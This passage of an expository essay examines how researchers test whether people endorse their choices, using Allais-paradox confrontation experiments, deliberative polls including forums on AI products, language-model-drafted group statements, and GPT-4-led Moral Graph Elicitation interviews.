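|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gamble 1 as in Gamble 2, and the same in Gamble 3 as in Gamble 4, so they seem to give no reason to prefer either gamble in a pair. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 pays the same as Gamble 4. Anyone who picks Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 should therefore apparently also pick Gamble 3 over Gamble 4.

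This argument relies on the independence principle. If someone prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q*, she should still prefer it after both have been mixed with the same third lottery *r* in the same proportion:

if *p* ≻ *q*, then λ*p* + (1 − λ)*r* ≻ λ*q* + (1 − λ)*r*

Here ≻ means "is preferred to", and λ is the probability of playing *p* or *q* instead of *r*. In the Allais problem, *p* is a certain $500,000, *q* is a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, and λ is 0.11. The mixtures are Gambles 1 and 2 when *r* is $500,000, and Gambles 3 and 4 when *r* is nothing.

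Ordinary caution can't explain the common pattern. Suppose a person values each sum of money at some amount *u* and weights it by its probability. If she prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then, after subtracting what the two have in common,

0.11*u*($500,000) > 0.10*u*($2,500,000) + 0.01*u*($0)

If she prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, the inequality is reversed. No values of *u* can satisfy both inequalities, even if she is very cautious about risk.

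Suppose Ruth has accepted the independence principle and chosen Gambles 1 and 4. She could defend any of these changes.

| What she changes | A reason she might give |
|---|---|
| Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 | Tickets 12 to 100 make no difference. If I want the safe half-million on the other eleven tickets in one pair, I should want it in both. |
| Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 | I was dazzled by the word "certain". Ten tickets pay five times as much and only one pays nothing. |
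| The principle | If I took Gamble 2 and drew ticket 1, I would have thrown away a certain fortune. With Gamble 4 I would probably have won nothing anyway. |

Savage first picked Gambles 1 and 4. In *Allais's paradox* (reprinted in 2016), he concedes that introspection about such problems seems to count against his theory. But he then switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and said he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the common choice of 1 and 4 was reasonable. The principle can't settle which gambles to take because, as Infante and colleagues point out, it allows both 1 with 3 and 2 with 4.

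### Arguing with people about their choices

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They asked 29 people to make choices like these with imaginary money. People who had violated the principle then read an argument for it, people who had followed it read Allais's argument for violating it, and everyone chose again. Violating the principle was still the most common pattern.

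A sample of 29 is too small to show much, but researchers in Germany recently repeated the test with 147 people and real money. At first, 60 people violated the principle. After reading the case for it, 32 of them changed their choices to follow it. But 33 of the 87 people who had followed the principle began to violate it after reading the case against. The number of violators therefore rose from 60 to 61.

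If the researchers had argued only with the violators, violations would have fallen from 60 to 28, and they could have reported that more than half of the violators had recognised their mistake. But an argument for the other side was also quite persuasive, so a change of mind after hearing only one side is weak evidence of what a person endorses.

### Confronting people with their own answers

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which principles they accepted before pointing out any conflict. Their 110 laboratory participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw six general rules drawn with coloured circles. The rules included independence and transitivity. Transitivity requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it applied to a later choice or to make that choice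 themselves. They then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because earlier participants often violated the rules when choosing between them. Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between their lottery choices and the rules they had accepted. Participants could change a lottery choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Any of these decisions could determine their payment.

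About 85% of participants accepted each rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule as a control, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Only about 11% accepted those, so people weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw. But people who accepted a standard rule were no better at following it. They violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't accept it, and chance could explain the difference.

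The table shows what people did when they saw that they had broken a rule they had accepted. The last two rows come from a simpler version that 500 people completed online. The percentages leave out a few cases in which people changed both answers, or changed a lottery choice but still broke the rule.

| Rule the person had accepted | Kept the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed the choice to fit |
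|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules, laboratory | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Independence only, laboratory | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposites of the six rules, laboratory | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 41% | 22% | 31% |

When people in the laboratory resolved a conflict between a choice and a standard rule, they changed the choice almost four times out of five, which is the main evidence that violations of these rules are often mistakes. But counting the conflicts they left unresolved, they changed the choice less than half the time. For independence, the principle that divided Savage and Allais, they more often left the conflict as it was, so the results for that principle are closer to Slovic and Tversky's than the overall figure suggests. An earlier version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices are Mistakes* (2019) concluded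 that most violations in the sample were mistakes, but the published article claims only that violations can be mistakes.

The online results are more worrying, because people who had accepted a rule changed their choices to fit it as often when the rule was the opposite of independence as when it was independence itself. Nielsen and Rehbeck think online participants were less attentive and gave noisier answers. The participants did distinguish between the rules at the start, since 75% accepted independence and only 25% accepted its opposite. But their later revisions don't show that they preferred independence.

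Some people may also have trusted the rule without working out whether they agreed with it. Online participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%).

### One investment described in two ways

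People can also see that their choices conflict without anyone stating a principle. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to choose between imaginary retirement investments described in different ways. For example, a 25% chance of a high income can also be described as a 50% chance of reaching a second stage that offers a 50% chance of that income. Of the 237 students who took part in two sessions, 26.1% at first chose differently depending on whether the researchers described an investment in two stages or one.

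The researchers showed students pairs of their own choices and asked whether it made sense to choose the same thing or different things in the two cases. Whenever students could change one choice, they could also change both or keep both. As a control, about half of the pairs shown already matched. Students who attended both sessions revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and 1.9% of the matching ones. Inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of possible cases to 8.4% by the end of the second session.

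The 1.9% shows that students didn't change their answers just because they had the chance. It doesn't rule out a wish to look consistent, because a student with that wish would leave a matching pair alone. The control with opposite rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study tests for this better, since it gave people conflicts that they had little good reason to settle in the rule's favour.

However, students were no more consistent by the end on one of the principles that Benjamin and colleagues tested, which concerns whether people compare what they get with what might have happened instead. If students had only wanted to look consistent, they would probably have revised those choices too. Ruth made a similar comparison when she rejected independence on the grounds that ticket 1 is worse for someone who could have had a certain fortune. Perhaps people endorse making such comparisons.

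### Why the results differ

The studies' results differ partly because the researchers challenged different people. Slovic and Tversky argued both with people whose choices followed the rule and with people whose choices broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people only conflicts with rules they had accepted, and did not challenge choices that followed a rule. Violations in their study could therefore fall much more easily than they could rise.

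How researchers present the principle also matters. People may accept a general rule drawn with circles easily but find it hard to apply. In the laboratory, people were least likely to resolve conflicts between their choices and the three rules that involve mixing lotteries, including the rule they had accepted most often. They may have rejected what those rules required, or they may not have understood the explanation. Slovic and Tversky explained how the principle applied to the choice at hand. This is clearer, but it doesn't show whether people accept the principle in general. Benjamin and colleagues broke independence into six simpler parts, so students had less to understand at once.

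Studies also differ in who presents the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck had people choose the rules themselves, because they worried that people would revise out of embarrassment if an expert told them they had broken a rule. But deference to experts can't explain all the revisions. In the German experiment, 53% of people who read the case for the principle moved to the position it recommended, compared with 36% of those who read Allais's case. If people had only been obeying the experimenter, the two figures should have been about the same.

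Finally, study designs differ in how easy they make it to keep the conflict. In the laboratory, people could keep it by doing nothing, while online they had to say whether they still wanted the rule and whether they still wanted their choices. The share keeping a conflict with independence was 47% in the laboratory and 40% online, but the overall pattern of responses didn't differ significantly.

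Tiredness seems to matter more. In another version of the laboratory experiment, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule. They accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. At their first chance to resolve a conflict with a given rule, they left it alone 33% of the time. At their last chance, they did so 65% of the time. Researchers should therefore show each person only a few conflicts and ask why they leave any unresolved, since they may be content with the conflict or may just not want to think about it again.

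Forcing tired people to choose would not solve the problem. In the main laboratory experiment, 37% of people kept the conflict. Had they been made to resolve it, the share of all participants who changed their choice to fit their principle could have been anywhere from 47% to 84%.

### Practice without confrontation

People can become more consistent without being shown where their choices conflict. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) gave 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 choices between lotteries five times. Participants received no feedback, and they could avoid or delay a choice at a small expected cost. The share whose choices fitted expected utility theory, which includes independence, nearly doubled to 40% by the last round. The number of people violating independence, transitivity and several other principles fell steadily.

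Some of the revisions in confrontation experiments may therefore come from seeing the question again. As with reflective prompts, the researcher needs a randomly assigned comparison group, in this case one that reviews its choices without seeing the conflicts.

Asking people again doesn't always remove conflicts. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) had 96 people predict events such as whether Theresa May would call an election, then answer related questions and predict again. Nobody pointed out their inconsistencies, and they resolved few of them in the second round. The study tested forecasts, not preferences, but it suggests that people need more than one extra attempt to become consistent through practice.

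Choices can also become more consistent without people endorsing them. Someone who is bored by the fourth round may start taking the safer lottery every time, which makes her choices look more consistent although she is thinking about them less. Dohmen and Gerasimou found that people took less time as the experiment went on, but this could equally mean that they were bored or that they had worked out what they wanted.

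### Does revising a choice show that it was a mistake?

Infante and colleagues object to the idea that researchers can recover a person's true preferences by correcting for her mistakes. They argue that this assumes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that keeps her from acting on them. Nobody has explained the psychology of such an agent, and there may be no consistent preferences to recover.

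One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Being told that you own a mug seems a poor reason to more than double its value, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Infante and colleagues accept that some errors are clear, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity, because almost everyone would rather pay less, but there is no such agreed standard for valuing the mug.

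Ruth's plans could be like the mug. In another experiment they describe, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Similarly, Ruth might plan a call with her sister if asked at lunchtime and plan to watch videos if asked at ten at night. If the researcher shows her both plans and she chooses the call, she may have formed that preference when she saw the plans together, rather than having wanted to call all along.

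The reply is that people's revisions can be evidence of what they want even if they have no inner rational agent. Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation of a rule a mistake if the person wouldn't maintain it after fully understanding the rule and her choices. She accepts the rule herself and decides whether to keep it, so the researcher doesn't need to know what a perfectly rational version of her would want. Benjamin and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who treats a purified preference as an account of what matters most to someone, "which the agent can affirm or dispute".

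This reply seems right. If Ruth understands the conflict and changes Thursday's plan, she prefers the principle to that plan, at least for now. But that doesn't show her first choice was a mistake, because the earlier plan may have matched what she wanted when she made it. Benjamin and colleagues make a more modest assumption, that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would want with full deliberation and no errors in reasoning. They found that reconsidering made students' choices much less erratic but didn't systematically change how much risk they took. That fits the assumption, but it would also fit students settling on a consistent answer for the first time.

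Even the narrower conclusion holds only if Ruth understands the principle and isn't just deferring to it. The online participants who revised to fit the opposite of independence had accepted that rule themselves, but it is hard to believe they had discovered what they really valued. The people in Germany who changed their choices after reading one argument might have changed them back after reading another.

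The researcher can check for this. After Ruth replaces Thursday's videos with a call, the researcher gives her the best case for keeping the videos, perhaps that she has a long workday on Thursday and her sister is also free on Friday. If she still prefers to call, the researcher waits a month, then asks her to plan another week in which her sister is free, without mentioning the principle. If she plans a call again, that is good evidence that she endorses the principle over her want for videos on such evenings. If she goes back to videos, the researcher should show her the conflict again before drawing any conclusion, because she may have changed her mind about the principle or merely forgotten it.

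## Deliberation in groups

Deliberative elicitation means collecting people's judgments after they have received information and discussed it with others. The best-known form is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. A researcher who dislikes phones may not try very hard to give Ruth the best case for keeping her videos. In a group, people who disagree with her will raise objections more readily, including some he would never think of.

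### How a deliberative poll works

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the public and survey it before anyone has seen any material.
2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree with one another checks it for balance.
3. Participants join randomly assigned small groups, where a moderator takes them through the arguments without revealing a view.
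4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who hold competing views.
5. Everyone answers the original questions again, in private.
6. A control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing and takes no part in the discussions.

The groups don't vote and don't have to agree. The control group shows how much opinion would have changed anyway, for instance because of the news. If support for a proposal rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 54% in the control group, the estimated effect of taking part is 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points.

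### Shared rules and private wants

A deliberative poll can collect judgments people make with better information, and judgments they still hold after hearing reasons and objections, but it is an expensive way to learn about someone's regrets or standing wishes.

Group deliberation also suits shared rules better than private wants. For example, a group of strangers can usefully discuss whether video apps should stop after an hour unless the user asks to continue, because the rule would apply to all of them and each knows something about its effects. A night nurse might point out that a fixed bedtime cut-off would be useless to her, and a father might describe what happens when his son's app keeps playing.

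Other group members can help much less in deciding whether Ruth should want her own videos less. They don't know what her evenings are like, and having to describe them to strangers would make her more likely to give the respectable answer. Also, a majority has some claim to set a common rule, but not to decide which of her wants she approves of. Group deliberation is most useful for Ruth when her view depends on what everyone else does, as with the students who would pay for everybody to leave TikTok but wanted to be paid to leave if others stayed.

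### America in One Room

For *America in One Room*, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019 discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered the surveys at home. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) analysed the 26 of 47 proposals on which Republicans and Democrats were furthest apart. The table shows some of the largest shifts.

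| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn child | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

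The parties' average positions moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the change was statistically significant compared with the control group. They moved apart on a few, such as a "Green New Deal", where the gap widened slightly because Republicans came to dislike it more.

People who had started at either end of the 0-to-10 scale became more moderate on average on all 26 proposals. Some of this shift could happen without deliberation, because someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or move down, so a control group is essential. Fishkin and colleagues report that the changes remained significant on all 26 proposals after allowing for the control group.

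Participants also felt warmer towards the other party, by 13 points out of 100 among Democrats and 14 among Republicans, while feelings in the control group hardly changed.

Unusual openness to persuasion probably doesn't explain the shifts, even though participants chose to spend a weekend discussing taxes with strangers. Before the event, participants and controls gave almost the same answers about whether people who strongly disagree with them have good reasons.

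### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the participants and the control group again in July 2020. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 proposals into one score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Participants' scores had moved much of the way back towards their original values. Some difference remained, but it seemed to disappear once the researchers compared it with changes in the control group.

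Their voting intentions differed much more. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged with politics, so they followed the campaign, learned more and came to believe their opinions were worth hearing.

This explanation accounts for only part of the difference. For the lead to be 24 points larger, roughly 12 voters in every 100 would have to switch from Trump to Biden. The researchers estimated that the shift in policy views over the weekend raised the probability of intending to vote for Biden by about 2 percentage points, or 6 among people with middling scores. Changes in engagement affected whether people intended to vote at all, but did not significantly affect whether they chose Biden.

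Fishkin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a public consultation is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh, so it hardly matters if opinions revert once memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news. This is a good defence if a government will act on the results within weeks, but a weaker one if somebody wants to claim that the participants endorse the new policy, since it is doubtful that people endorse a view they hold only while they are with those who argued for it.

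But reversion doesn't prove that the September view was shallow either, because participants may have forgotten good arguments or heard better ones during the campaign. To find out which, the researchers could have sent the original briefing to a random half of participants before the July survey. If that half had returned to their September answers, forgetting would be the likely explanation. Otherwise, the explanation would be either that they had learned something new or that they needed the group to maintain their September view.

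### Polls on how AI should behave

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab have used the method to ask how AI products should treat people. Their 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants in four countries, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024). Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes a second forum, with 887 people in five countries, about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that after the second forum, fewer participants accepted that AI would make people feel less lonely, but fewer also thought that more proactive agents were intrusive.

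In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed glasses with a built-in AI assistant that can record what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the results.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
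| The glasses decide what to capture but ask permission first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| The wearer controls when the glasses process and capture anything | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people use the glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% | 20.6% | 8.5% |
| There are no rules about using the glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 64.5% |

Opposition to glasses that record without being prompted rose by 18 points, but support fell by only 2.2. The share of people with no answer fell by 9.4 points and the share in the middle fell by 6.4, which together match the rest of the increase. So most of the change probably came from people forming an opinion rather than giving one up. This is what one would expect on such an unfamiliar subject if preferences are often constructed.

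A control group answered both surveys, but the published results compare its answers with the participants' only for the survey before the event, so readers can't tell how much opinion would have changed without discussion. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* does describe comparing results with a control group. It covers an October 2025 poll on regulating automated decisions, with 202 participants and 273 controls nationally.

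Another forum, in November 2025, involved 503 people in the United States and India, and six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft. Participants were wary of letting AI agents handle medical or financial tasks, but Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were more open to it with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they preferred agents to ask about their culture rather than infer it from their location or language.

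These judgments about what products should do don't show whether participants endorse their own use of such products. For example, a participant could vote for an approval button and then press it every time without reading what they are approving.

### What causes the change

Participants in a deliberative poll read a briefing, hear other people's reasons, expect to give their own, and spend hours with a group whose approval they may want. Any of these could change their answers. Changes that come from information and reasons count in favour of the new answers, while changes that come from a wish to fit in count against them. Gastil complained in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* (2018) that the field had no integrated theory of what obstructs deliberation or what exactly it achieves.

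Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) separated some of these causes in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, an experiment within a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Participants discussed two local issues, airport expansion and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. A random half discussed the airport first, and the other half revenue first. Partway through, everyone had received the same briefing and knew they would discuss both issues, but each half had discussed only one. Differences between the halves at that point therefore came from the sessions.

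The sessions had a large effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, and only a slight effect on opinions about the airport, which had been a local controversy for years. This suggests that discussion has the most effect when people start without much of an opinion. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of good arguments from that of group pressure, since the sessions involved both.

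Fishkin and colleagues cite this experiment and a later one as evidence that information alone changes opinions little or not at all. They also argue that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify a view. This seems plausible for taxes, where the reasons can be checked, but is less reassuring for matters of taste. People who have to explain themselves may settle on whatever view is easiest to explain, as some students apparently did with their posters.

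Discussion can also keep people from being swayed by how an issue is presented. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson (2003) had people read an article that presented campaign finance reform as a matter of either free speech or limiting special interests. Among people who didn't discuss it, opinions depended on which article they had read. Discussion eliminated this framing effect in groups that included readers of both articles, but made no difference in groups where everyone had read the same one. Discussion may therefore help only when the group includes people who have read the other side.

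An experiment with more groups could separate the causes further. In this invented example, 1,500 people consider the proposal that video apps should stop after an hour. Researchers randomly assign them to five groups of 300.

| What people do before the final survey | Support |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Read the briefing | 52% |
| Read the briefing, expecting to explain their view to others | 57% |
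| Read the briefing, expect to explain their view and discuss it, then answer privately | 65% |
| The same, but answer by a show of hands | 71% |

Information adds 2 points, expecting to explain one's answer adds 5, discussion adds 8 and answering in public adds 6. The organisers should announce the show of hands only after the discussion, because people may argue differently if they know it is coming. Some of the 8 points from discussion could still be due to social pressure, because people who adopt a view to fit in may keep it when they answer alone.

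The last two rows also contain less information than 300 separate people would provide, because people who have talked together tend to end up with similar answers. If each group has *m* members and the correlation between the answers of members of the same group is ρ, then *n* people are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent people. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05, 300 people are worth about 207.

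### Who speaks, who writes and where the group leans

Confident people may talk most and have the most influence. The usual remedy is a moderator who invites quieter members to speak. In the 2025 forum on AI glasses, software moderated by managing a queue, nudging people who had said little and stepping in when anyone was uncivil. Over 90% of participants agreed that everyone had the opportunity to take part, but this doesn't show how much influence each person had. The researchers could check whether groups moved towards the original opinions of the members who spoke most, and whether those members tended to be men or university graduates.

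The moderator may also influence people. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their human moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group with his or her own views. In the forum on glasses, 20% agreed that the software sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The questions differ, so the results don't show that software is worse, but 20% is high enough to justify reading the transcripts.

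Whoever writes the briefing also has influence. Advisory committees and opposing experts are there to limit it, and the reviewers for the forum run with six companies included outside organisations such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. Even so, in all ten national samples that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports for 2023 to 2025, more people said after deliberating than before that AI had a positive impact on their lives, with increases of 1.1 to 11.8 points. They may have learned about real benefits. But AI companies helped to organise these events, so it would be worth giving random halves of a sample different briefings, one drafted by supporters of the technology and one by critics, with each side correcting the other's factual errors. If the two halves reach similar views, the choice of author has little effect.

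A balanced briefing also can't make up for missing options. Participants discussed three proposals about what the glasses should capture, but leaving out the camera was not one of them. Organisers could let the groups add their own proposals before the final survey.

Another objection, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that discussion pushes groups further in the direction they already lean. Members hear more arguments for the majority's side, and they adjust their views to match the others. Deliberative polls mix people at random, present both sides and keep final answers secret, which should weaken both effects.

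The Dallas results fit Sunstein's prediction on some issues and contradict it on others. The analysis of feelings about the parties included 178 Democrats and 120 Republicans, and weighting the party averages by those numbers gives a rough overall position for party members, excluding independents. On the minimum wage, party members moved from about 6.3 out of 10, in favour, to 4.8, slightly against. On admitting fewer refugees, they moved from 4.8, almost neutral, to 3.3, further in the direction they already leaned. A better test would compare the roughly forty small groups to see whether those that began more favourable to a proposal became more favourable still.

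### Group statements written by a language model

A deliberative poll produces a table of individual answers, but a committee or a company often wants a single text that the group can accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) had a language model write one. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question, without talking to one another. The model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, much as in an election, to choose which drafts to show. Members criticised the winning statement, and the model revised it.

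Participants preferred the model's statements to those of a human mediator about 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants given the task, so the result doesn't show that the model would beat a professional mediator. People also found the model's statements clearer and less biased, and group members' opinions were closer together afterwards. A further test with a representative British sample gave similar results.

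That is a promising first result for drafting. In a related paper, *Generative Social Choice*, Fish and colleagues have a model write a short list of statements rather than a single text, chosen so that each sizeable part of the population gets one it agrees with. This seems fairer when people are really divided. The forums on AI products use software only to moderate the discussion and help each group word its questions for the experts, and every participant still fills in the final survey alone.

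Preferring a statement isn't the same as endorsing it as one's own view. Suppose Ruth's group has discussed the one-hour limit, and she sees these two invented statements:

- **A:** Apps should help people stop when they want to, while respecting their freedom to choose.
- **B:** Apps should stop after an hour, and nobody should be able to change that.

A participant can pick statement A over statement B even if A isn't her own view. For example, she may think apps should stop after an hour unless the user asks to continue, which A doesn't say, but pick A because B is worse. She might also prefer A because it is better written, or because she thinks it fairly summarizes what the others said.

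Choosing drafts by predicted rankings may make the problem worse, since members have little reason to rank a statement last if it commits nobody to anything. Convergence after the process is also hard to interpret, because members may have understood one another better or may just have adopted a fluent text that appeared to speak for everybody.

A researcher who wants to measure endorsement should ask each group member privately, "Is this your own view?", make it easy to answer "partly" or "no", and let them rewrite the statement. The researcher can ask separately whether they would accept it as a compromise. It also helps to ask what the statement implies for a particular case, such as whether an app may start the next video at midnight without asking. If ten people call the statement their own view but split five to five on the midnight video, they agree on the wording but not on the rule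 it implies.

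## Reflective interviews led by a language model

A language model can interview Ruth alone, which spares her from describing her evenings to strangers. Unlike a survey, it can ask follow-up questions. At the end, it writes a short description of what she cares about and asks whether she agrees with it. But people readily agree with a fluent and flattering description, so Ruth's agreement is informative only if she would have rejected a description of someone else.

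### From a slogan to a card

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, a method developed to help decide how AI assistants should behave. The paper defines a value as something a person looks for when making a choice, and not merely as a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a proper talk, but only the intimacy counts as a value.

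The method has five steps.

1. The person picks a concrete case and says what ChatGPT should consider when replying. In one case, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework.
2. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4, asks what the person pays attention to when making choices of this kind. If the answer is a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule protects. If the person is stuck, it asks about a time when they lived by the value, or about somebody they admire.
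3. The model checks that these things matter to the person for their own sake and lists them on a values card, under a title and a short summary.
4. The person asks for changes or accepts the card.
5. The person reads three stories, each about a fictional character who moves from one value to another, and says whether the character became wiser.

Suppose Ruth's case is someone who has watched videos for an hour on a working night and asks whether to carry on. She starts with "People should have some self-control." The model asks what self-control is good for on such a night, then asks about an evening that went well. Ruth remembers one when she laughed at a few videos and then rang her sister. The model drafts this invented card:

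**Evenings that do me good**

Enjoy the videos while they cheer me up, and notice when they have stopped.

- LAUGHTER that lifts my mood after a hard day
- MOMENTS when I keep watching only because the next video has started
- CHANCES to talk to my sister while she is free
- MORNINGS when I am glad of how I spent the night before

This is more useful than "self-control" because a designer could use it to decide whether an app should start the next video. But it doesn't show whether Ruth endorses her want for the videos. She could accept every line and still not know whether she would like to want them less, so the researcher has to ask her that separately, with the card in front of her.

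### Stories about becoming wiser

The researchers use the stories to rank the cards. If most readers agree that a character became wiser by moving from one value to another, the researchers draw an arrow from the first to the second. The arrow applies only to that kind of situation. The cards and arrows make up the "moral graph". The researchers then rank the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. If readers judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D also gets some credit for being wiser than B, even if nobody compared the two.

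Here, a new value is "wiser" only if it clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with something else that matters. To write a story, GPT-4 first looks for something that both values are about. In an example from the homework case, a character who wanted to instil discipline realises that the aim had always been a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can foster it better than discipline alone.

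Readers of that story would find it hard to answer that the character became less wise. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they craft the stories to imply a gain in wisdom, so answering that the character became wiser may only show that the reader followed the plot. GPT-4 could presumably write an equally good story about a parent who encouraged curiosity, watched his son abandon one hobby after another, and learned that curiosity achieves little without discipline.

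A researcher could test this by giving a random half of readers the reversed story. Suppose 80% of those who read the original see a gain in wisdom when the character moves from discipline to curiosity. If only 30% see one in the reversed story, readers are mostly judging the values. If 75% do, they are mostly judging the storytelling.

The finished graph contained only one small cycle, a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This suggests that people's judgments were coherent, but the graph would also have few cycles if GPT-4 consistently favoured certain values and readers went along with it. Klingefjord and colleagues say that the model could bias the stories, and that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people.

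### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose among the homework case, a question about abortion from a Christian girl, and a question about the weapons used in the January 6 riot. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

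| What participants said | Share |
|---|---|
| They felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| They had gained respect for the other participants | 75.2% |
| They had learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

For comparison, two other representative samples of 300 people voted on short comments about how a chatbot should behave. The interview method scored higher on every relevant question, so people seem to prefer it to voting on comments, though they may simply have liked getting 15 minutes of polite attention. The method's developers also ran the evaluation.

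Klingefjord and colleagues describe the 89% in two ways. In the main text, participants saw their own value between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that its position was fair. In an appendix, 89% of people with a "less wise" value endorsed the winning value over their own. These claims differ because Ruth can think that her card lost a fair vote and still prefer it. The first description is safer to rely on, but under it the result doesn't show that anybody adopted the winning value.

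The 89.1% is closer to what a researcher wants to know, but nobody in the trial had to tell their own card from a wrong one. When a new card seemed to express the same value as an earlier one, the software showed the participant the earlier card instead, and 95% of participants felt that their final card represented them well. The software may have matched the cards correctly, but some people still accepted a card written from somebody else's interview.

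Participants also saw cards written for their own case and for the other two, and chose the ones they thought would be wise to apply in their own case. They picked 38.2% of the cards from their own case and 38.3% of those from the other cases. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the cards generalise to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are vague enough to suit very different cases, such as a pregnant girl and a boy who won't do his homework. The software had also selected cards similar to each participant's own value, which would tend to hide any difference.

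In one published interview, a Christian participant ended up with a card she objected to. She began by calling abortion murder. After several questions, the model drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She replied that this should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The model told her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users and asked whether she was satisfied. She said no. It then asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the model thanked her for submitting her value.

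The card omits her exception, and it went into a graph meant to guide replies to other people. Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success because it moved from a slogan to a personal value. But she had stated her objection clearly three times, and a count of submitted cards would still include hers.

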